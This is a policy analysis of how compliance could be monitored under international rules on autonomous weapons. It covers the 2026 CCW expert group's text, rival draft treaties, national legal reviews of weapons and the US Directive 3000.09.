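Traceability provides evidence by letting people reconstruct what a weapon did and why. It was missing from the December draft but had returned by July 2026. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed a paragraph on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and urged states to keep it. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms in international humanitarian law, and he tried to save the paragraph by adding explanations. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version mentions none of the four terms.

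Traceability was the most valuable of the four for a monitor because it would have given states a reason to keep the logs on which most of the other checks depend. A state can still keep these logs, and an armed force that wants to learn from its accidents will. But other states can no longer cite an agreed text when they ask for the logs.

The rule on understanding also changed. Under the December draft, states should ensure that operators and commanders understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. The chair told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, so under the revised text it is enough that these things can be understood. An examiner could have tested the earlier requirement by questioning a sample of operators, but a state might satisfy the revised one by providing a good manual, even if no operator has read it.

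### Duties or a list of suggestions

Delegations spent much of the final week debating the sentence that introduces the measures of control. The ICRC, Bangladesh and Belgium wanted the measures to be mandatory. Canada, Australia and Israel wanted them to be examples, from which a state would choose those the circumstances required. Pakistan said the measures were not "a menu from which states may select according to convenience", but it could accept wording that made them neither mandatory nor optional. Norway thought the chair had found such wording and called it "quite clever".

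The formula gives a monitor no clear test, though it may be clever diplomacy. Suppose a navy reports that it sets no limit on how long its munitions search for targets. The navy is in breach if time limits are mandatory, but if they are one option among several, the monitor has to find out what the navy does instead and judge whether that is adequate in context. The navy will know far more about that context than the monitor.

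Alongside its objections, the United States considered three measures necessary in every attack under existing law: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It found the chair's wording too weak in one place, because the text required only that people be able to limit a weapon's effects, while in its view the law requires them to do so as necessary. It also thought the text should include measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, but only as far as feasible. A monitor could ask for a written record of the chain of command and the assessment for every attack, though the elements do not oblige anyone to produce one.

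The word order caused almost as much trouble. The drafts had "human judgement and control", and the final text has "control and human judgement". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had asked for the word "human" to apply to both nouns. Pakistan feared that readers would otherwise infer that a machine could control itself. Britain supported the change because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that armed forces use. It seems to have had in mind devices such as a software fence that stops a munition from leaving its area. Such a fence is useful and an engineer can test it, but if these devices count as control in themselves, a state could report a high degree of control over a weapon that no person is watching.

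People may exercise the control "directly or indirectly", a phrase Italy still used to describe the outcome after adoption. Indirect control includes decisions made before the weapon starts, such as its design and mission plan. Sri Lanka called the term a legal loophole. Singapore defended indirect control by citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. The Phalanx gun supports this point. Still, a state that relies on indirect control should have better planning records than one whose operators approve each target, because there is no later human decision to examine.

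Ireland proposed that people should "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Finland read this as a demand for continuous direct control. Norway read it more narrowly, as requiring that somebody be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon when the law requires one because circumstances have changed. Pakistan explained that a diligent commander complies with a rule about care whatever the weapon can do afterwards, whereas a rule about capacity requires an ability to act. Inspectors would much prefer a rule about capacity because they can test an ability in a trial, but to test care they would have to reconstruct what a commander knew and did.

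### The lost paragraph on manufacture, acquisition and transfer

Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. They could keep or transfer "the minimum quantity necessary" for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy these weapons when the need ended. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates that some found "shall" unacceptable because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, and that the subject might return in treaty negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal, and Armenia regretted that the text did not address transfers and the danger that weapons end up with someone other than the intended buyer.

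These are the activities that arms inspectors usually check. Factories and warehouses stay in one place, so inspectors can visit them in peacetime, count what is there and recount a year later. A transfer leaves records in two countries, so inspectors can check the buyer's records against the seller's. The use of a weapon, by contrast, may last a few minutes in a combat zone, and the attacking force controls almost all the records. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also dropped the references to design and development. The remaining text deals mainly with use, which is the hardest activity for outsiders to check.

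The paragraph would not have been easy to verify either. Two munitions may look identical but run different software, one version lawful and the other not, so an inspector could not distinguish them by counting. The ban also covered only weapons that cannot be used lawfully at all, and a state is unlikely to admit having any. But the paragraph would have given inspectors a reason to enter a factory or depot, and counting weapons would at least have been a start. A rule about quantities retained for training would also have made an annual declaration natural.

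### Reporting, verification and periodic review

The December draft has no article on any of these. Its closest provision is the voluntary exchange of practices in legal reviews. After adoption, in den Bosch summarised the final elements as a description of the weapons, the application of IHL, control and human judgement, measures to reduce risks, and responsibility and accountability. None of these headings appears to cover a mechanism for checking.

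In the English transcript of the preparatory meeting, France lists "verification measures" among the contents of the report. This is most likely a misleading translation of the French *contrôle*, which can mean either control or checking. The phrase comes between the prohibitions and the measures to reduce risks, where the measures of control belong.

The text does not provide for inspectors, in part because the group's task was limited. As France and Portugal reminded the others, the group was to formulate elements for a possible instrument and had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. A chapter on verification would have been odd when states did not yet know whether the text would bind anyone. Türkiye said that even the paragraphs containing the word "must" only reflect obligations each state already has, so they create no new obligations for a state that has not joined the relevant treaty.

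### Why states resist outside scrutiny

Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance with IHL, but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. It argues that existing law fully covers these weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for more restrictions, and that autonomy may reduce the harm that weapons do. China reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. It objected to the word "responsible" in "responsible chain of command" as subjective, and said that how states understand responsibility and legal obligations is an internal affair on which there can be no uniform standard.

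Such views rule out comparisons between states, but a monitor could still check each year whether a state follows its own declared method. Neither Russia nor China offered to publish such a method.

Türkiye was mainly concerned about secrecy, and wanted it understood that nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. The concern is serious, because an enemy who knew how a weapon recognises a tank could learn to disguise one. But most of the evidence in the table does not involve source code. Observers can time how long a sealed weapon takes to respond to a stop command, and can read the length of a flight from a mission log without learning how the software works. It is harder to prove that the software tested is the same as the software in service. Türkiye also opposed any reading that would require constant direct human control or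 make the group's work a step towards a binding treaty.

The United States and several of its allies objected to making human control a legal standard in its own right. Australia said most plainly that control and human judgement are a means of complying with IHL, not a separate obligation. Israel agreed and wanted the text to focus on the lawful result instead of how people reach it. A good argument for this view is that IHL already applies to every party to a conflict, and a separate rule on control might forbid a defensive weapon that protects civilians better than a slower human would.

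The drawback is that weak control is not a breach by itself. A force could spend two seconds approving each target for a year, and a monitor could object only after an unlawful attack, and would then have to prove that the attack was unlawful. This is a serious weakness in a standard meant to prevent harm. Supporters of a separate rule want to be able to intervene before the attack.

These positions explain Austria's fear that national interpretations will diverge. Sri Lanka described how interpretations might diverge even within a single armed force, with commanders under pressure invoking "operational context" to lower the threshold of control and nobody able to say that they had broken a rule.

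Two proposals for the next mandate came closer to monitoring. India suggested that states could use the group to discuss how they are implementing the agreed elements at home. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states implement their IHL obligations, as a confidence-building and transparency measure. Neither proposal would let one state check another's claims, but regular exchanges would create a series of national statements, so other states could ask about changes from one year to the next. Both proposals came from states cautious about new rules, which makes them easier to adopt by consensus than anything stronger.

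### The mandate of 21 November 2026

The GGE asked the review conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. Governments disagreed about how to continue. Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments, and it thought simply renewing the old mandate would be inadequate. India preferred further deliberation, and Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States wanted the work to run for several years, with more sessions and with subgroups on particular legal and technical questions. Panama saw little value in repeating the old discussions, so it proposed cutting them to five days a year if the conference could not agree on negotiations.

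Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. These included just over half of the convention's parties (66 of 128). During the conference the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but neither figure was enough under the consensus rule.

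The conference ended on Saturday 21 November, a day later than planned. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL was sufficient. Delegates then approved a draft final document, CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1, that gives the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an international instrument. They postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished, when the group is to recommend one.

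The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Both assessments are fair. The new task, to "elaborate an instrument", is stronger than the previous one of formulating elements for an instrument, and the reported mandate does not exclude clauses on monitoring. But states that oppose a binding treaty have conceded nothing about the outcome.

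Leaving the legal form open will probably make monitoring clauses harder to write. A government might accept an annual report on operator training if the report is voluntary, but refuse it if it is compulsory. Until the government knows which the report will be, it is safer to keep the clause vague. Supporters of monitoring may accept weak wording in the hope of getting a binding protocol, and end up with that wording in a voluntary framework.

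They could start with the issues left unresolved in September. France listed legal reviews of modified systems, limits on changes to mission parameters, the technical features of tests, and the practical side of accountability. All four could produce records a monitor needs: a dated list of modifications, a log of parameter changes, test results, and investigation files. France and the United States both want more expert work on modifications, so a requirement to document them may be easier to agree on than a chapter openly called "verification". Time is short, however. The group met formally for 30 days over the past three years, and at the same pace it would have 20 days for the whole instrument.

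## Monitoring clauses in draft treaties

States and campaigners have been drafting treaties on autonomous weapons, or outlines of them, since 2019. These drafts contain few monitoring clauses that the GGE could borrow when it elaborates its instrument in 2027 and 2028. They go into detail about which weapons to ban and how people should control the rest, but only one, from a group of mostly Latin American states, contains fully drafted clauses on reports and meetings. None would create a body of experts or set out how to establish the facts after a suspected violation.

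### The proposals

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic wrote *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an outline from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It combines a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, bans on certain weapons, and specific duties for all other weapons that select and attack targets. Docherty answered common questions about the outline in a companion paper of the same title (February 2020) and made the legal case for it in *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty* (2020). Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) lists older treaties as possible models.

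Argentina and others' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) is a full legal text for a sixth protocol to the CCW. Its 11 sponsors included Kazakhstan, Nigeria and the Philippines. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, they tabled a new version in 2023, when Colombia, Palestine and Peru joined them. The monitoring clauses may differ between the August 2022 and 2023 texts.

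The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia responded with a rival text, Australia and others' *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It is structured like a treaty, but its last article states that it creates no legal obligation. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that the sponsors submitted draft articles under the same title again in 2025. By then there were 11 sponsors, and the new ones were all from central and eastern Europe.

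Two 2023 proposals by individual states are also relevant: Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* and a paper by the State of Palestine. The ICRC working paper of August 2026 is more recent but narrower, since it only suggests changes to the GGE's text.

| Proposal | Duty to report | Meetings of the parties | Expert or technical body | Complaints and fact-finding | Updating as technology changes | Entry into force |
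|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019, and the papers of 2020 | Yes, but contents left open | "Regular", with no interval | Silent | Verification and cooperative compliance, with no procedure | A general duty meant to cover future technology; no amendment procedure | A threshold, with no number |
| Argentina and others, 2022 | Every year, to the other parties | Every year | Silent | Consultation between states; no fact-finding | An optional technical annex with regular updates; no procedure | Silent |
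| Australia and others, 2023 | Only inside each state | Silent | Silent | Each state investigates its own incidents | Silent | Silent |
| Pakistan, 2023 | Silent | Silent | Silent | An oversight and redress mechanism, not yet designed | A possible technical annex; no procedure | Silent |
| State of Palestine, 2023 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Audits, with no auditor named | Silent | Silent |
| ICRC, 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

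Some of these omissions matter less than others. The ICRC was commenting on a list of elements, which had no place for closing clauses. A protocol to the CCW could also rely on the convention's general rules for entry into force. The lack of an expert body is more serious, because diplomats at a yearly meeting can't judge without experts whether a software update has changed what a weapon attacks.

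### Reports and meetings

Under Article 7 of the 2022 draft protocol, each party would report every year on its compliance "and other relevant matters". The reports would go to the CCW's Implementation Support Unit, a small secretariat, which would circulate them before an annual conference. Delegates could then read one another's reports in advance and come with questions.

The draft does not specify what the reports must contain, so a state could write each year only that it had complied. Two other articles might supply more substance. Article 3 would oblige each party to make rules for registering, tracking and analysing its autonomous weapons, so that it can hold commanders and manufacturers to account. Article 4 would oblige parties to be transparent about "all aspects of the development" of these weapons, including how they review them. But the draft does not require a party to include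 its register in its annual report, and the next paragraph of Article 4 makes the exchange of information on reviews voluntary, which a government could cite to keep its reviews secret.

A standard form would solve much of this. It could have fields for the number of weapons of each type in service, the software version they run, any changes since the last report and the number of weapons one operator may supervise. The annual conference would be an obvious place to ask about changes from one year to the next.

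The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted reports to "facilitate independent monitoring" and regular meetings to review how the treaty was working, identify gaps and set goals. Researchers and campaign groups could monitor independently only if the reports were public. The draft protocol would send the reports to the parties but does not specify whether they would be published.

The draft articles by Australia and others provide only for each state to report and investigate incidents internally, much as the GGE's December 2025 draft did. The only monitoring in the articles is by commanders, who may need to watch a weapon while it operates to protect civilians. This precaution is sensible, but it would give other governments no information.

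### Checking what a state claims

In 2019 the campaign suggested "detailed verification measures or cooperative compliance mechanisms". Three months later Docherty asked for both, and for national laws with criminal penalties. In cooperative compliance, unlike verification, the other parties ask a state to explain a problem and then help the state correct it. This is easier for governments to accept, but it depends on the state admitting the problem.

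The two longer papers of 2020 go no further, leaving the details of reporting, verification and meetings outside their scope. Human Rights Watch adds that older treaties offer ample precedent. This was a reasonable choice for outlines meant to win support for negotiations. But the precedents mostly concern objects that an inspector can find and count, such as landmines. Human control also depends on orders, software and staffing, so negotiators would have to invent more than the reference to precedent suggests.

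Under Article 6 of the draft protocol, parties to a dispute would consult each other directly, through the UN Secretary-General or through other international procedures. If one party suspected that a neighbour's unsupervised munitions had attacked a convoy, it could ask for an explanation. If the neighbour replied that it had investigated and found nothing wrong, the draft would offer only more consultation. It sets no deadline for an answer and gives nobody the right to see the munitions' logs.

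The ban in Article 3 would also be hard to apply because, read literally, it would require a complaining state to prove two things. It covers weapons whose autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" whose use does not comply with IHL or the dictates of public conscience. A separate paragraph partly solves this problem by requiring parties to keep meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life, but negotiators would do better to replace the "and" with "or".

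Pakistan was the most outspoken about verification. It called compliance and verification provisions "key ingredients" of binding rules and argued that the GGE should not lend legitimacy to national measures, because nobody can verify them. It also thought voluntary transparency measures made sense only as an addition to binding rules. Yet its proposal has just one paragraph on the subject. States would develop an "effective oversight and redressal mechanism" for suspected, reported or documented violations, through international measures, national measures or both. If they chose only national measures, the mechanism would be open to Pakistan's own objection that nobody can verify such measures.

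The State of Palestine paid more attention to evidence. It proposed that manufacturers build in technical features such as digital logs, and that the mechanisms for tracing an attack back to the people involved be audited. It did not propose letting other states read the logs or choose the auditor. Still, the two proposals would fit together well, because such logs would provide evidence for the annual reports in the draft protocol.

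### Detailed limits or a general duty

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots argued that clear prohibitions make monitoring and enforcement easier. This is true of only some prohibitions in its outline. It wanted to ban weapons that select and attack people, whether or not a human controls them. An engineer could check much of this by examining the target profile, since a profile built on the heat or shape of a human body differs from one built on a tank. The outline would also ban weapons that become too complex for their users to understand. This prohibition is much less clear, because whether a weapon is too complex depends on the users and their training as well as on the weapon.

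The ICRC proposed a similar ban in August 2026, with wording close to the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It would forbid weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and weapons with target profiles that otherwise represent people. The ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It also feared that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. The rule would suit monitors because it contains no numerical limits that would become outdated as weapons got faster or more accurate. Borderline cases would still cause disputes, such as a target profile that matches any moving source of heat.

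Rules about the degree of control are harder to write. Suppose a treaty allowed a munition to search for targets for at most 30 minutes. The munition's log would show whether a force had complied. A munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour can get 50 kilometres from its starting point in that time, while one flying at 300 kilometres an hour can get 150 kilometres away, which makes the area within reach nine times as large. A force that switched to the faster munition would still be complying, although its commander would know far less about what the munition might meet. A published limit also helps the enemy, who would know how long to keep vehicles hidden.

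Lists of forbidden technology can become outdated even faster. The State of Palestine wrote in 2023 that designers "shall" avoid data processing based on AI and machine learning, because users could not understand or predict it. Taken literally, this would exclude most modern image recognition, including software that might distinguish a bus from a troop carrier better than older methods do. The GGE had already warned in 2018 against defining a threshold of autonomy by technical criteria alone, because the understanding of autonomy changes with the technology. Australia and others reprinted this conclusion.

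A general duty avoids these difficulties. The campaign wanted the duty to apply to the use of force rather than to particular devices, so that negotiators would not have to predict future weapons. Docherty also expected it to close loopholes in the more specific rules. The draft articles by Australia and others also take a general approach, though for a different purpose. They require "adequate reliability" in the circumstances of use and make the lawfulness of relying on a machine depend on its expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. These terms will still apply to the weapons of 2040, but two armies could interpret them very differently.

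Docherty answered the charge that "meaningful human control" is too abstract by arguing that law often relies on abstract standards, which courts, commentaries and government practice make clearer over time. One of her examples is "effective control" over an armed group. In 1986 the International Court of Justice decided that United States financial aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful intervention but did not amount to effective control of the rebels. The example supports her point, but it also shows how much clarifying a standard depends on a court with a case and evidence before it. The drafts provide for no court, so unless some other body interpreted the duty, each state would interpret it for itself. The facts about human control would also mostly remain in military files.

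The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, or GCSP (2024), told the GGE that without detailed requirements states might resort to "nominal human control", particularly because automation bias tends to grow as weapons become more autonomous. The State of Palestine's proposal defines a human input as nominal if it adds no wider information to the decision, as when an operator clicks to accept a target without considering what it is. Under the proposal, the weapon then still counts as autonomous. This is a good definition, but to apply it a monitor would need to know what the operator looked at before clicking.

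Article 36, which introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", said at a GGE meeting covered by Reaching Critical Will that such terms are an "overarching shorthand" and need more specific obligations to give them substance. The ICRC (2023) had also called for "more specific and practical regulations", and in August 2026 it urged states to keep the level of detail in the GGE's measures on control.

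The campaign's outline has both general and specific rules, and Human Rights Watch found a model for this in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 contains the general duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Articles 51 and 57 turn it into narrower rules, such as the duty to verify targets and to give warnings where possible. These rules have lasted for half a century partly because they contain few numbers. A treaty on human control would need numbers for outsiders to compare states, so it would also need a way to change them.

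### A general duty with a technical annex

A treaty's annex holds technical details and is often easier to amend than the main text. The main text might require states to limit where and for how long an autonomous weapon searches for targets. The annex could then set numerical limits for each class of weapon, such as 20 square kilometres for a loitering munition over land, and specify how the weapon's log must record its position. It could also contain the form for annual reports and a standard test of the stop command.

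Each year a technical group would compare the reports with developments in the weapons and propose changes. The conference of parties would decide whether to adopt them, and armed forces would get a fixed period, perhaps a year, to adapt their software and orders. The general duty would still cover weapons that had no figures in the annex yet, so a state could not avoid the treaty by fielding a new weapon.

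Article 7 of the 2022 draft protocol would allow an arrangement like this. The parties "can decide" to add an annex with technical provisions on how autonomous weapons function, which they would then update regularly. Pakistan also thought its treaty might need a technical annex, which states would negotiate after agreeing on the prohibitions and regulations. Neither proposal specifies who may suggest an update, how the parties would vote, or whether an update binds a state that voted against it. These questions matter more than the contents of the first annex because they determine whether it will ever be updated.

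The most cautious solution is to bind each state only to the updates it accepts. But after three updates, up to four versions of the annex could be in force among different parties, and a monitor would have to apply different limits to two armies with the same munition.

If updates require consensus, all parties have the same limits, but any one of them can block a change and keep the old figure in place. The state that had bought the faster munition could keep its 30 minutes legal simply by objecting. A state that wanted a looser limit would need every other party's agreement. The draft protocol leaves decision-making to rules of procedure that the parties would agree on, and those rules would probably require consensus because the CCW usually works that way.

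International shipping conventions use a third method, tacit acceptance. An update takes effect after a set period unless enough states object, so governments that do nothing count as having agreed. This prevents delays caused by inattention or slow parliaments. It does not overcome determined opposition, and the treaty would have to specify whether an objecting state blocks the update for everyone or only exempts itself. A majority vote that binds all parties would be even faster, but few military powers would let other countries set limits on their weapons.

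Different parts of an annex could have different amendment procedures. Tacit acceptance seems suitable for report forms, log formats and test methods, which affect how states show compliance but not what they may do in battle. Limits on the weapons themselves would probably need consensus and would change slowly, so negotiators could choose units that will remain suitable as weapons improve. For example, they could limit the area searched rather than the number of minutes, because faster munitions can cover more ground in the same time.

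### Whether monitoring would keep the military powers out

If monitoring is strict, only states with few autonomous weapons might join the treaty. The rival drafts give this objection some support. No leading military power sponsored the draft protocol's annual reports, while the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea backed a text that includes no reports to other states. In a 2024 submission, the United States presented that text as a way to spell out how existing IHL applies, a purpose that does not require international monitoring.

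*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the review conference's final report. Because the GGE must develop its instrument by consensus, any opponent can insist on removing monitoring clauses from the draft and may then still decline to join the finished instrument.

The broad scope of the campaign's proposed treaty could add to the resistance. The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and attacks targets based on sensor data, including the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. Docherty expected it to leave such systems largely unrestricted, because they have narrow tasks, target munitions, not people, and allow a human override. But their owners might still have to report on them, and navies are unlikely to want to disclose the settings of their last line of defence.

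Pakistan is an exception to the pattern because it asked for verification despite having nuclear weapons and a large army. It also warned that without agreed rules, states would have to defend themselves with whatever capabilities they had, which would feed an arms race. A country that fears a richer rival's weapons has good reason to want inspections. Supporting them in principle is also easy while nobody has drafted a clause that would open the country's own depots to inspectors.

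Supporters of a treaty reply that it can change the behaviour of states that never join. Docherty argued in both of her 2020 papers that a ban creates a stigma that can influence outside states and armed groups. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) concludes that willing states should go ahead even if others refuse. The coalition counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. It pointed to a CCW procedure that lets a majority of the parties, 65 or more, call a conference to negotiate a protocol.

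The papers offer too little evidence of this influence to support the argument. Human Rights Watch's main example of a successful ban on a new technology is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed the weapon before anyone had used it in war. But the CCW's own parties adopted that protocol, so it mainly shows that military powers can accept a ban within the CCW. Blinding lasers are also a much narrower class of weapons than autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges. The protocol has no reporting or inspection clauses, which may have made it easier to accept.

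Stigma is also likely to enforce some rules better than others. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that attack people, journalists and investigators could sometimes recognise such a weapon from its remains, and the state that used it would have to account for using it. A state outside the treaty that cut its operators' decision time from two minutes to ten seconds would leave no comparable trace. It might feel bound by the norm of human control and sincerely believe it was complying, but nobody else could check, because it would not be filing reports or opening its logs.

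Trade could extend some of the monitoring rules beyond the treaty's members. If members agreed to buy autonomous weapons only if they had tamper-resistant logs and a tested stop command, manufacturers in outside countries would have to add these features to their export models, and might then find it cheaper to build them into every model. Allies that plan operations together could also ask each other how they supervise such weapons. Both routes would depend on members being important customers or partners, so the number of medium-sized military powers that join matters, even if the largest stay out.

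## National weapons reviews as the first layer of monitoring

International law already obliges most states to check their own new weapons, which gives negotiators who want monitoring something to build on. The duty is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out the review itself and does not have to show anyone the result.

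### The duty and who has it

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, France, Russia and China, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are not. The ICRC argues that non-parties also need to review their weapons, because a state that doesn't know what its weapons do cannot be sure of using them lawfully. The United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

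The protocol does not prescribe a procedure. In a typical review, defence ministry lawyers obtain a description of the weapon and its intended use, along with its test results. They check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. They then consider whether particular uses would be unlawful. They may approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns. States generally accept that reviews should continue from the first studies of a weapon until it enters service.

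Lawyers reviewing a weapon judge it by its normal or expected use and do not have to foresee every way a commander might misuse it. Their assumptions about expected use may be the most valuable part of the review file for a monitor, because they give a baseline for later checks.

Nobody keeps an official register of the states that carry out reviews. In the mid-2010s researchers usually counted fewer than 20 with a formal procedure. The true number is probably higher now, since that count is old and some governments may review weapons without announcing it. Even if the number has doubled, most parties to the protocol have no known procedure that a treaty on autonomous weapons could build on.

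### Turning reviews into a check on human control

*Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper by Article 36, the British organisation named after the provision, proposes that national reviewers also check whether a weapon allows enough human control. It was written for the GGE's first meeting, when some governments wanted a new legal duty of human control and others thought national reviews made one unnecessary. The paper combines the two positions by having reviewers apply a new duty. Existing law gives them no specific basis for rejecting a weapon over weak human control. A new duty would provide one, and reviewers could apply it to technologies that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen.

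The reviewers would ask questions such as these:

- Which objects match the target profile besides the intended targets, and do people match it?
- How did testers check the matching, and what could make it less reliable in other conditions?
- Can a commander restrict the area and time enough to judge the consequences of each strike?
- How many attacks can the weapon make after activation, and what does it report back in the meantime?
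- Can the commander switch it off or change its limits once it is operating?
- Who answers for an unlawful attack, and who for a technical failure?

The answers depend on one another. For example, a weapon with a broad target profile might need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter search than one with a narrow profile. The organisation therefore did not set a threshold for sufficient control. This makes the questions flexible, but it also means that reviewers in two countries could answer all of them honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

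International guidance would have to narrow that gap. The proposal calls for guidance on how to assess human control and lists the information reviewers would need: the weapon's purpose and specifications, test data from realistic conditions, and a description of the chain of responsibility. It also takes a broad view of what counts as new. If an armed drone starts taking targeting instructions from a separate computer, reviewers should examine the two together, even if neither is new. A software change can also require a further review. Negotiators would probably need to settle some matters the paper leaves open, such as minimum test standards and a common form for recording the assumptions behind an approval.

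The Netherlands had argued a month earlier that meaningful human control already follows from existing law, and gave this as one reason not to write a separate rule. Article 36 replied that autonomy could stretch the meaning of legal terms such as "attack", so states should make the requirement explicit. In *Discussion paper*, her short announcement of the proposal, Minor (2017) also stressed that national reviews alone would "certainly not be a sufficient mechanism".

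### A munition that changes three times

The hardest practical question is when a modified weapon needs another review. Suppose a state approves a loitering munition that searches for armoured vehicles on its own. The reviewers assume that on each mission it will search 10 square kilometres of farmland for 20 minutes and pass about 10 civilian vehicles. In tests, the software mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an armoured one. On these invented figures, about one mission in 100 would end in an attack on a civilian vehicle.

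A year later the manufacturer supplies new recognition software that can find tanks under camouflage nets. It finds more tanks but makes 1.5 mistakes per 1,000 civilian vehicles. The update should trigger a new review under both the proposal by Article 36 and the ICRC's view that any change affecting how a weapon selects or attacks targets requires one. A ministry that classifies software updates as maintenance might still skip the review.

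Then a better battery doubles the search time to 40 minutes, so twice as many civilian vehicles pass below. The case for a new review is less obvious, because the munition recognises targets exactly as before, and a lawyer could reasonably say that the way it selects them has not changed. But reviewers approved the munition on the assumption that a commander's knowledge of the area would be at most 20 minutes old, and they should at least re-examine that assumption.

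Finally, a commander doubles the permitted area to 20 square kilometres of similar farmland, and the number of civilian vehicles doubles again. The state has neither bought nor modified anything, so no engineer or procurement official has a reason to consult the lawyers. The protocol also covers new "methods" of warfare, but using the same tactic over a larger area is hardly a new method. This change would probably not trigger a review unless the reviewers had made the limit of 10 square kilometres a condition of their approval.

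| Version | Civilian vehicles passed per mission | Mistakes per 1,000 vehicles | Mistaken attacks per 100 missions | New review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | 10 | 1 | 1 | Already done |
| New software | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Longer flight time | 20 | 1.5 | 3 | Yes, but a lawyer could argue otherwise |
| Wider area | 40 | 1.5 | 6 | Probably not, unless the approval set a limit |

Together, the three changes multiply the risk by six. But if the ministry held a new review only when a change more than doubled the risk, none of them would trigger one. The ministry could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one that reviewers examined in full. The longer flight time would then trigger a review, since three mistaken attacks per 100 missions is three times the approved figure.

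Even with that solution, risk could keep growing, with each full review accepting a little more than the last. If the reviewers approve the munition with the longer flight time, three per 100 becomes the new baseline, and the wider area only doubles it. A fixed ceiling would stop the growth. Reviewers could also keep the original approval on file and explain how far the weapon has moved from it.

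The surroundings can change too. If refugees begin to use the roads in the permitted area, the munition may pass 100 civilian vehicles instead of 40, even though its software, battery and orders are the same. This change wouldn't trigger a review if reviews start only when someone modifies the weapon, so reviewers also need a fixed date for the next review.

### The American senior review

The United States publishes its procedure in some detail. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, revises the 2012 policy that introduced "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this phrase means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The directive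 does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

The directive requires a legal review and realistic testing for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Many autonomous weapons also need a "senior review", in which high officials approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the head of research for the first decision and the head of acquisition for the second.

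Before the weapon enters service, the officials must verify that its design, training and tactics have been shown in practice to let people exercise judgement. They also check that trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off, and that the armed service has a way to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use that could lead to failures. The directive defines failure broadly enough to include human error and poor interaction between people and machines, so in principle this monitoring could detect the refugees on the road or an overworked operator. But the directive sets no maximum number of weapons per operator and no minimum time for a decision.

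Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The Phalanx gun fits this description. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode probably does too, although Patriot's record in 2003 is a good reason for senior officials to review such weapons. Exempt weapons still need legal review and testing, and the Pentagon's acquisition rules must require someone to document why the exemption applies.

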